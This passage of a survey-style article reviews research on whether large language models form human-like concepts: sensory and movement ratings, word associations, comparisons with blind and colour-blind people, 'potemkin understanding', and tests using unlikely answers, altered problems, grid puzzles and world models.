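where *n* is the number of words and *d* is the difference between a word's two ranks. Suppose people rank four words by smell in the order coffee, flower, brick, justice, and a model swaps the first two. Then Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

The table shows some of the results for the OpenAI models. Several of the figures come from an earlier version of the paper, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*

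| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Excitement | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Ease of picturing | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Movement of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median of the 7 features not about a particular sense or movement | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the 11 sensory and movement features | 0.35 | 0.57 |

People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as another person would. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven features that don't concern a particular sense or movement, they found no sign that the model did worse. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4.

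Xu and colleagues then compared which words each model treated as similar overall, across several features. For the OpenAI models, agreement with people was only slightly lower for the senses than for the non-bodily features, but much lower for movement. For the Google models, agreement was about equally poor for the senses and movement. So the evidence that bodily features are harder for models is stronger than the evidence that movement is the hardest. They suggest that movement may be difficult because people write about it less, or because learning about it depends more on having a body.

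As with pain, knowing about an experience is different from having it, so a high score wouldn't show that a model's concept of a flower is tied to experience the way a gardener's is.

Low scores are hard to interpret too. GPT-3.5 was fairly good at telling concrete words from abstract ones, but scored only 0.26 on how easy things are to picture, even though concrete things are generally easier to picture. The model probably had the information that a lamp is easier to picture than an obligation, but it may have used the scale differently from people.

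A training experiment supports this explanation. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, started with GPT-4o-mini, whose overall pattern of sensory and movement ratings correlated with people's at only 0.19. They trained it further on human ratings of English words, and the correlation on a separate set of 1,572 words rose to 0.72. Training on ratings of Dutch words raised the correlation on the English words to 0.58, so the model had learned something more general than a list of answers. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but agreement on movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. Training on questions and answers about the senses helped much less, so the improvement depended on the training format.

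In this case, a small amount of unusual text, a list of words with ratings beside them, either supplied much of the knowledge the model lacked or taught it to report knowledge it already had. The ratings had to come from people with bodies, but the model had still never smelled or touched anything. This is another reason not to treat its agreement with human ratings as a measure of experience.

### What comes to mind without prompting

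Rating a word for emotion is easier than thinking of the emotion unprompted. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list associations for abstract words such as "justice" and "availability", and compared the results with people's lists from two earlier studies. A person given the word "art", for instance, may list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert or the idea of creativity.

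In the larger of these tests, the models listed four properties for each of 293 words. Another language model sorted the properties into four groups: senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and verbal associations. Feelings and other internal states made up 33% of people's answers, and verbal associations made up 26%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the figures were about 14% and 45%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave fewer answers about feelings and more verbal associations than people did.

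Models and people could have similar totals but differ on individual words, so Chlapanis and colleagues checked whether the models linked the same words to feelings, for example, as people did. The best model's correlation with people, averaged over the four groups, was 0.38. The researchers estimated that the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97. In the other test, which used 235 abstract words and different categories, the best model reached 0.37 and people 0.92. Larger models were no better than smaller ones, and the results of models from different companies were much closer to one another than to people's.

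The same models did far better when they only had to give ratings. On 751 nouns and 14 features, including colour, emotion and morality, the best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.87 for people, and larger models generally did better. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models averaged 78% of the human level for ratings but only 32% for lists. They seem to encode a good deal about how abstract words relate to feelings, but they seldom include it in their lists. Similarly, some of Tümay's trainee chemistry teachers knew an idea but used it only when reminded of it.

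Besides lack of experience, translation could explain some of the gap. In the larger test, people responded to German words and the models to English translations, so the models probably couldn't have scored 0.97. The gap was about as large in the other test, though, so translation can't explain all of it.

Another possible reason is that companies train their models to be helpful assistants, and a helpful assistant asked about "justice" may give something like a definition. Chlapanis and colleagues could test this on two models. With the same prompt, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 0.45, and the version trained as an assistant scored 0.36. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, the scores were 0.41 and 0.37. The wording of the request also mattered. Claude's score rose from 0.27 to 0.34 when the researchers asked for the first things an ordinary person would think of, but all three of the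 leading models did worse when asked to recall moments they had personally experienced.

None of these changes brought a model even halfway to the human level. But the test measures what a model tends to say about a concept, not what it can do with that concept. A lawyer who listed only "court", "law", "fairness" and "judge" for "justice" might still be very good at deciding cases.

### Concepts in a model trained only to predict text

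Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* by examining a model's internal activity instead of asking for its opinions. They mainly studied the base version of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which was trained only to predict the next token, on more than 15 trillion tokens. The base model is therefore a better test of what text can teach than an assistant also trained on people's feedback.

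The researchers gave the model descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word. With 24 worked examples in the prompt, it gave the exact word 89% of the time. They recorded the model's internal activity after each description, treated this activity as the model's representation of the concept, and calculated how similar the representations were to one another.

These similarities correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are in meaning, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed set of numbers. The representations also assigned objects to categories such as animals and food with 91% accuracy. When used to predict people's ratings on 52 more specific scales, such as how fast different animals are, they reached a median correlation of 0.82.

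The model did less well at predicting how people judge pictures. In an earlier study, people looked at photographs of three objects and chose the odd one out. The model's representations predicted their choice 52.4% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits even a perfect method to about 67.7%, so the model's score was a little over halfway between the two. It fell short most on colour, then on texture and shape.

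Some of the model's shortfall comes from how the comparison was set up. People saw a photograph of one particular mug, which may have been bright red, whereas the model had only a description of mugs in general. The model's representations also helped predict people's brain responses to the photographs, mostly in areas that deal with what an object is. In areas that handle earlier stages of vision, a set of numbers derived from people's own similarity judgements predicted the responses better.

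The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that models match people less well on how things look and feel than on other aspects of meaning. A model could also organise concepts much as people do while giving odd ratings on a scale from one to five. Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out that a model doesn't necessarily use these representations of concepts when it writes ordinary text.

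### What people blind from birth know about appearance

Many real people, like the imaginary scientist Mary in her black-and-white room, have never seen a colour. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print. Both groups were asked to sort the cards by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour.

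The blind and sighted groups agreed closely about shape (a correlation of 0.81) and texture (0.77), but much less about colour (0.35). Sighted people made piles of white animals, pink animals and black-and-white animals, while the blind group's piles showed no such pattern. Llama 3 also had the most difficulty with colour, then texture, then shape.

Blind people had trouble with colour even though it was the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted people labelled their colour piles with one or two words and mostly chose the same ones, whereas their descriptions of shape were long and varied. If blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour.

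Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers. This doesn't work for colour, because animals of very different kinds, such as polar bears, swans and sheep, can all be white.

The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the wolf, but most blind people chose the gorilla. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. About 55% of blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, while 75% of sighted participants said skin. The scales are too fine to see easily.

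Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied to the study in a letter, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, which attributes blind people's difficulty with colour to the language they hear. Reporting bias could cause this difficulty, because a sighted speaker has little reason to mention that a polar bear is white.

Large language models learn such facts. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, note that in earlier work only half of blind participants described bananas as yellow and polar bears as white, compared with all the sighted ones. GPT-4, by contrast, describes aardvarks as brown and axolotls, a kind of salamander, as pink. But it has the advantage of being trained on an enormous amount of text. Even its predecessor, GPT-3, was trained on as much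 as a person could read in 20,000 years, according to an estimate that Xu, Peng and colleagues cite. So if a blind person doesn't know an animal's colour, that doesn't show that language can't convey it.

Blind people understand a great deal about how colour works. They know that orange is more like red than like green or blue. Even a blind four-year-old in one study knew that physical objects have colours, that ideas don't, and that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. In a later study by Bedny's group, blind and sighted people understood equally well that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why (National Eye Institute, 2021). The blind participants could also apply this understanding to objects they had never heard of, as Emma Barratt reports in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*. In the terms used for boiling, this knowledge is usable in new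 cases and at least partly organised by a rule, even though it comes without the experience of seeing.

Hauptman and colleagues tested one such rule, that people make things colourful for a reason. They asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, in which colour was useful for one object (such as a book of fairy tales) but not the other (such as an instruction manual).

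Blind people's estimates correlated with the sighted average at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. In both groups, the estimates closely followed separate ratings of how useful having many colours was for the object. When asked about the fairy tales, one blind participant explained that "colors grab a kid's attention", while a sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful.

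GPT-4's estimates correlated with those of both groups at 0.50, and like them it gave more colours to objects that benefited from being colourful. But a few of its answers were very odd. For example, it gave a roll of scrapbooking tape far more colours than people did. It justified its estimate for instruction manuals with a sentence beginning "Most I've seen", a phrase it presumably learned from text written by people who had seen them. The researchers could not tell whether it had worked out why people make things colourful or had matched the objects to similar ones in its training data.

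Blind people, however, learn from more than text. They have handled toys, fruit and pets, and they know from experience what it means for a surface to vary from place to place. Their concepts also reflect what they have been able to touch. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* describes a study in which people acted out words silently. Blind people used gestures about as often as sighted people for objects that can be handled, but less often for animals and for objects too large or remote to handle. Research with blind people can therefore show how much someone can learn about colour without sight, but not how much anyone could learn without any senses.

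People can also know an object's colour without using it to categorise the object. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately, but didn't use colour when they sorted the same foods into groups. This resembles the models that rated words accurately for emotion but rarely mentioned emotions themselves. One possible explanation for both is that people tend to think of features they have often used, so someone who has never picked out a ripe tomato by its colour may be less likely to think of its redness.

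### Colour metaphors

People also use colours to talk about things that have none, as in "green with envy", an example from AIhub's interview with the researcher Douglas Guilbeault, *Statistical or embodied?* (2026). In *Statistical or Embodied?*, Nadler and colleagues (2025) compared how adults with full colour vision, colour-blind adults, painters and ChatGPT handle such metaphors. All four chose colours for abstract words and interpreted familiar and unfamiliar metaphors, according to the Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*.

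Colour-blind people and people with full colour vision made very similar choices. ChatGPT was consistent from one attempt to the next, but its choices differed considerably from those of both groups. It also often gave incoherent answers when the researchers asked it to reverse its colour associations or explain a new metaphor in context. The painters were more likely than the other participants to draw on their experience of colour when interpreting new metaphors.

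The painters' results suggest that working with colour adds to what people learn about it from language. But painters also read and talk about colour more than most people do, so language may explain part of their advantage. Guilbeault told Stanford University (2025) that the findings showed a need to combine the view that people learn colour from language with the view that they learn it from experience.

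Colour-blind people who confuse red and green did not make unusual choices as ChatGPT did, which makes it harder to attribute ChatGPT's choices simply to a lack of colour vision. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports a similar finding for the emotions that people connect with colours. Red-green colour-blind people gave nearly the same answers as others, whether they saw patches of colour or only the colours' names. The researchers concluded that language and general knowledge probably produce these associations, at least in adults. However, colour-blind people still see many colours, so their answers are weak evidence of how someone who has never seen any would respond.

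ChatGPT's poor match with people may also depend on the task. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss found that GPT-4's ratings of how strongly particular colours go with particular concepts correlated strongly with people's. Again, a model did better when it judged a proposed connection than when it had to come up with one.

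### Why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 don't isolate the effect of images

If text leaves out what things look like, training on images should help. Xu, Peng and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-3.5, which they classed as text-only, with GPT-4, which they believed had also trained on images. They measured how strongly people's ratings for each of the 18 features correlated with their ratings for sight, finding a correlation of 0.69 for ease of picturing and 0.01 for taste. They then checked whether GPT-4 had improved most on the features closely correlated with sight.

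The models tended to improve more on features more strongly connected with sight. This connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across features. For Google's PaLM and Gemini, the figure was 26%. We would expect these results if images helped, but they are also compatible with other explanations.

The two models differ in much more than training on images, and OpenAI has not published the details. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to isolate the effect of vision. GPT-3.5 also did especially badly on sight and ease of picturing, so these features had the most room for improvement. A model that was simply better at following the instructions could have produced the same pattern without any training on images.

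Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, a later model, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-4. They took this as support for their conclusion that models still struggle with the senses and movement. Because DeepSeek-V3 was trained only on text, the result also suggests that a model can match GPT-4's ratings without training on images.

Training on images doesn't guarantee good ratings either. GPT-4o-mini can process pictures, but its ratings for sight had almost no correlation with people's (−0.08) before Wu, Conde and colleagues gave it extra training.

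Researchers disagree about whether GPT-4 counts as a model trained on images. Hauptman and colleagues used a version from June 2023, called it text-only, and treated its answers about colour as evidence of what language can teach. Xu and colleagues collected answers from GPT-4 in late May and early June of the same year and treated it as a model that had learned from images. GPT-4 can't be good evidence both as a text-only model and as one trained on images. If it trained on images, its estimates of how colourful objects are don't show what text alone can teach.

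### Closer comparisons

A better comparison uses models from the same family. Chlapanis and colleagues compared the text version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with the image-and-text version at two sizes. The text version matched people's ratings better at both sizes, scoring 0.70 against 0.52 at the larger and 0.51 against 0.46 at the smaller. When the models listed associations for abstract words, the image-trained versions again did no better.

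This counts against the idea that adding pictures automatically gives a model more human-like concepts. It doesn't show that pictures are useless, because the paired models may also differ in other parts of their training. Most words in the listing task also named things that nobody can photograph, such as "theory", and pictures may matter more for words like "table". Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pezzelle and two colleagues, which found that training on images along with text brought models closer to people on pairs of concrete words but made little difference for abstract ones. Paik and colleagues' study of familiar objects also found only a limited benefit from images.

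To isolate the effect of images, researchers would have to train two identical models on the same text and give only one of them pictures as well. Chlapanis and colleagues point out that this comparison isn't possible with today's leading models, which all learn from images and have no text-only counterparts. Even in a matched pair, the model with pictures would have received more information overall, so it would be useful to give a third model detailed written descriptions of the same pictures. If the third model did as well as the one with pictures, the original text had left out things that words could have supplied. If it did worse however detailed the descriptions were, that would be much better evidence that pictures can teach a model something that text can't.

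## Tests of whether models can apply the concepts they define

A model whose ratings of "flower" match a gardener's may still be unable to use the concept. A more direct test is to have the model define a concept and then apply it to a new case. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested models this way on 32 concepts in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. The models defined nearly all the concepts correctly but made many mistakes when applying them. The researchers call this pattern "potemkin understanding", after Grigory Potemkin, the Russian minister who supposedly lined a river with fake village fronts to impress Catherine the Great.

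### Why exams work for people

Teachers can't test a student on every possible haiku, so they ask a few questions and assume that a student who gets them right would get the others right too. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and a student with any of those misunderstandings would get at least one question wrong on a good exam.

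To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that gives each relevant piece of text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. Call the correct interpretation *c*. A keystone set *S* is a smallest possible set of questions for which this holds:

if people could have the interpretation *f*, and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

In other words, nobody can get all the keystone questions right without having understood the concept.

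Suppose people have only three possible ideas of what a haiku is: three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (the correct idea), three lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any three-line poem. Asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku would then be enough to identify who has the correct idea, because only they would say no. But a language model might accept 5-7-5 poems only if they mention nature. It would pass this test and still wrongly reject a haiku about a bus timetable.

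An exam written for people is a valid test of a model only if any misunderstandings the model might have are ones that people have too. We have no particular reason to expect this, because models learn so differently from people.

### The 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as haiku and slant rhyme), nine ideas from game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The models were Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone and graded all 224 definitions themselves. Of these, 94.2% were correct.

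For each concept that a model had defined correctly, it then faced three tasks:

- **Classifying.** The model said whether an example was a true instance of the concept. Some of the poems came from recent competitions, economics doctoral students wrote the games, and psychologists labelled 40 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting.
- **Generating.** The model wrote a new example that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
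- **Editing.** The model changed something so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one, for example by completing a haiku with a piece missing.

The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is double the share of wrong answers, so that random guessing on yes-or-no questions, which is wrong half the time, scores 1. The models therefore misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. The other two rates are not doubled, because random guessing would not produce a valid sonnet, so they mean that 40% of the answers were wrong.

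Results varied widely around these averages. On psychological biases, Claude 3.5 made no mistakes in generating or editing, but it disagreed with the label counted as correct on about 31% of the Reddit classifications. That label was the majority view of three psychologists on whether a stranger's post showed a bias such as catastrophizing, so some of the disagreements may be reasonable. In game theory, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task.

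Some generation failures may be due to the extra conditions rather than the concept. At least one condition was impossible to meet. About half the time, the instructions for symmetric games asked for a payoff table in which no number appeared twice, counting both players' payoffs, but two players who choose the same action in a symmetric game get the same payoff. This could have affected at most seven of the 224 generated answers, so it doesn't explain the overall failure rate.

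### Models that disagree with themselves

In the study's best example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first and third lines rhyme. When it then had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". Asked whether those two words rhyme, it said they don't.

A model with a mistaken but consistent idea of rhyme would have judged its own poem correct. To see how often models contradict themselves, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine of them write five true and five false examples of each concept, then judge in a separate query whether each example fit the concept. The rates of disagreement, again doubled, ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini (the paper's text gives 0.02 as the lowest) to 0.64 for GPT-4o, which therefore disagreed with itself about 32% of the time. On game theory, Claude 3.5 scored 1.04, slightly worse than chance.

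Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models represent the same concept in conflicting ways. This conclusion fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only about 2% of the time but failed about half of the editing tasks, so its mistakes must have had some other cause.

Another test was fully automatic and used questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. When a model answered a question correctly, it wrote five more questions about the same concept and answered them. It also produced a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then graded all the answers without being told which ones had been altered. On average, the models got about 31% of the grades wrong, which gives a failure rate of 0.62 when doubled as before.

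The study describes 0.62 as a lower bound because the procedure misses cases in which a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it. But a model can also score badly for reasons that have little to do with its grasp of the concept. A model that approved every answer it graded would be wrong about all the altered answers and right about the rest, so it would score 1 no matter how well it knew the subject. The high rates for Gemini 2.0, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2-VL could partly reflect lenient grading.

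| Test | Reported rate | Share actually wrong | Lowest reported rate | Highest reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% | DeepSeek-R1, 0.47 | Qwen2-VL, 0.66 |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% | Claude 3.5, 0.23 | Qwen2-VL, 0.62 |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | Claude 3.5, 0.29 | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, 0.52 |
| Judging its own examples | 0.22 | 11% | o3-mini, 0.03 | GPT-4o, 0.64 |
| Grading its own answers | 0.62 | 31% | Claude 3.5, 0.36 | Gemini 2.0, 0.86 |

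### People who can define what they cannot apply

Mancoridis and colleagues describe GPT-4o's answers about rhyme as "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". That seems right for this example, but it is much less clear for the other failures, because they didn't give the test to people. They instead present selected examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. Many people who had memorised a definition of hyperbaton or of a mixed strategy Nash equilibrium would probably struggle to produce an example when asked.

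People can define concepts they can't apply. Tümay's trainee chemistry teachers could all define vapour pressure, but few could reason with it correctly. By the standards of the 2025 study, most of them had potemkin understanding. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) mentions a similar gap in people with certain clinical conditions, who can correctly say what someone else believes but fail to use this to predict what that person will do.

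Critics could also cite what the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. In their 2002 work, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, then lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. This shows that people often know less than they think, but it supports the objection less directly than Tümay's results do, because writing the explanation exposed the gap. Someone who couldn't explain a zip would have failed at the definition stage.

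Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that a correct definition alone may be too easy a test of understanding, so they also tried requiring a model to classify several examples correctly. Models that met this stricter requirement were only slightly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. But getting all ten right is a hard standard. If the questions were independent, a model that was right 90% of the time would meet it only 35% of the time.

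The 94.2% may also overstate the models' understanding, because writing a standard definition is easier than noticing a bad one. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers made definitions false by changing them slightly. There were 69 false definitions that every model accepted. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps first, accepted a false definition that at least one of the other models rejected. One of these definitions omitted the phrase "in a primary element", so it said only that a standby part starts up when a failure occurs, without saying where. The study suggests that reasoning models know enough to fill in what is missing and so overlook the omission. A human expert reading quickly might do the same. This explanation fits less well when a model pointed out the problem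 in its reasoning and accepted the definition anyway, as sometimes happened.

### Newer models

All seven models in the main 32-concept test date from 2024 or early 2025, and no one appears to have published a rerun on models from 2026. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), by one of the same researchers, is the closest substitute. It tests self-consistency on 491 concepts in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On average, the models recognised their own valid examples 94% of the time and their own deliberately invalid ones 83% of the time.

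Overall, this is about the same rate of self-disagreement as in 2025. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the concepts and instructions were different and the ten models included some old ones. One of them, GPT-4o, had contradicted itself about a third of the time in 2025 but came close to perfect agreement on several of the new tests, including some that involved writing and judging examples. So self-consistency seems to depend a good deal on which concepts researchers choose and how they ask about them.

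Models did worse on a task about multiple-choice questions. After answering a question correctly, a model had to rewrite it so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then solve the new question. The average score was 0.40 after correcting for chance, meaning that the models chose "none of the above" only about 52% of the time. A model could have failed by rewriting the question badly or by solving the new one incorrectly.

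A model can also be consistent and wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more self-consistent models were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that physicians had identified, even after allowing for the models' scores on a medical exam. This held only in comparisons between models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. With so few models, the link may have more to do with differences between companies' training methods than with consistency itself.

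Small models can still be much better at describing a strategy than at carrying it out. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), models played a market game in which competing sellers choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried one out in only 1 of 135. GPT-5-mini described correct strategies about as often and carried them out in 7% to 26% of cases, depending on the instructions. Neither model knew the game well, since both usually failed to describe a good strategy.

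### A facade or an argument inside the model

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, think the image of a fake village is misleading. GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the mistake, so its understanding was not just a facade. They argue that a language model consists of many mechanisms that work in parallel without central control, and that its output depends on which of them prevail.

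On this view, a bad rhyme has several possible explanations. The model may have no mechanism for rhyming, or it may have one that didn't become active, that it applied wrongly, or that other mechanisms outweighed. In one study, models failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. When researchers strengthened the reliable ones, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%. A model may also fail because it has to answer at once, and may succeed when it can write out intermediate steps.

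This makes failures weaker evidence that text teaches only shallow concepts, because the model may have learned the rule from text but something else overrode it. That explanation makes no difference to someone who just wants a poem that rhymes. The argument also doesn't show that GPT-4o had a working mechanism for writing rhymes, and Queloz and Beckmann accept that its answers alone can't settle whether it did.

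Other gaps come from how a model stored a fact, as when training on "A is B" doesn't enable it to produce "B is A".

### Answers that are unlikely as text

A model that has learned a rule should be able to apply it even when the correct answer is something nobody would normally write. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with tasks where the likelihood of the wording should not matter.

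In one task, GPT-4 had to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. It also reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it wasn't.

GPT-4 also made errors on rare versions of tasks. The cipher with a shift of 13 is a well-known internet convention, over a hundred times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something that "was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer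 wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

A system that predicts text is likely to make this kind of mistake whenever its decoding is unreliable. Suppose the letters alone make the correct message ten times as probable as some wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times as common in ordinary writing. A model that combines the two will favour the wrong message by ten to one. If its decoding were reliable, the letters would determine the answer almost regardless of how common the message was. People make a similar mistake when they misread a surname as a familiar word, but someone decoding one letter at a time should be able to decode an unlikely sentence too, if more slowly.

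The next year, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The effect of rare tasks almost disappeared at the original level of difficulty. For example, the model was 99.9% accurate at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 100% for the first letter. The effect came back on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. The likelihood of the answer still affected accuracy, which on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The model also tended to write more intermediate steps when the answer was unlikely.

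So training that rewarded correct answers reduced the models' tendency to favor familiar text but didn't eliminate it. Both sets of results are old, and the series seems to have no later test. Systems in 2026 have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so whatever remains of this tendency doesn't stop them from following long chains of unfamiliar steps.

### Familiar problems with something changed

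Researchers can also keep a problem's familiar form and change the rule or the details. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* (Ananya) describes a test in which GPT-4 had to add 27 and 62 in base 9, where columns carry at nine instead of ten. The answer is 100, whereas in ordinary arithmetic it is 89. GPT-4 did better than chance at base-9 sums, but much worse than at ordinary ones.

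Even a slight change of wording could alter a model's answer. Ananya reports on an experiment in which six models from about the same period judged whether one sentence implied another. The researchers kept only the pairs that a model had judged correctly and then slightly reworded one of the sentences, for example changing "Sweat built up upon his face" to "The sweat had built up on his face." On sentences that had not been in the training data, models changed up to 58% of their decisions.

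In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In their best-known example, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Accuracy fell for every model tested, though o1-preview's fell less than most.

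The usual interpretation is that the models had learned what arithmetic problems look like instead of what subtraction is for. That may be partly right, but there was also some reason to treat the detail as relevant. As Grice pointed out, people usually mention things because they are relevant, and textbook problems rarely include the size of fruit for no reason. A pupil who had only seen problems without irrelevant details might also misunderstand the question and subtract the five, even if they understood subtraction.

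Recent models seem to handle such tricks much better, though the evidence is thin. *Historical run · GPT vs Opus · May 2026* (2026) is one person's informal test of 94 short questions, including altered riddles, misleading wording and physical common sense. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 each answered 92 or 93 correctly. With scores this high, the test can no longer distinguish between the models, and it can't show whether they have learned to read more carefully in general or have become familiar with this sort of trick.

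### Correct answers from the wrong rule

A model may also reach a correct answer using a rule other than the one the test was meant to measure. In October 2025, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues studied this using puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are based on simple concepts such as inside and outside, or top and bottom. The researchers asked the models to state the rule as well as give the answer.

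When the models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour, the best were at least as accurate as people. But the rules they stated expressed the intended concept less often than people's did, and more often relied on surface patterns that happened to fit the examples. Anyone who looked only at the answers would have overestimated how well the models grasped the concepts.

When the models received the same puzzles as pictures, their accuracy dropped sharply, but a good share of the rules they stated were still the intended ones. The models often failed to apply these rules correctly, so accuracy alone would have understated their ability.

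A model's stated rule is also an imperfect guide, because the model may have used a different one. Queloz and Beckmann cite a case in which Claude's explanation described adding two numbers by carrying the one, although its internal activity showed that it had used a different method. The puzzles are also ambiguous, because a handful of examples will always fit more than one rule. A surface pattern that fits every example is a legitimate solution, and it counts as wrong only because the puzzle's designer intended a different rule.

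## Experiments that train models on a world whose rules are known

Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by building a small world and training a model only on records of what happens in it. They know the world's rules and everything in the training data, so they can leave out facts that follow from the rest and test whether the model can infer them.

A model trained on a world with known rules can predict its records well without having learned the rules. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if the column has room. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns rarely fill up until near the end.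 The program would score almost perfectly on a test that only checked whether moves were legal, even though it keeps no record of the board.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues then asked whether a model could learn the map of Manhattan from directions alone. They used a database of real taxi rides to generate routes through 4,580 intersections. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW", and the models learned to predict the next move. One model trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on routes that wandered at random.

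For new pairs of places, 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible, but the results of two further tests were poor.

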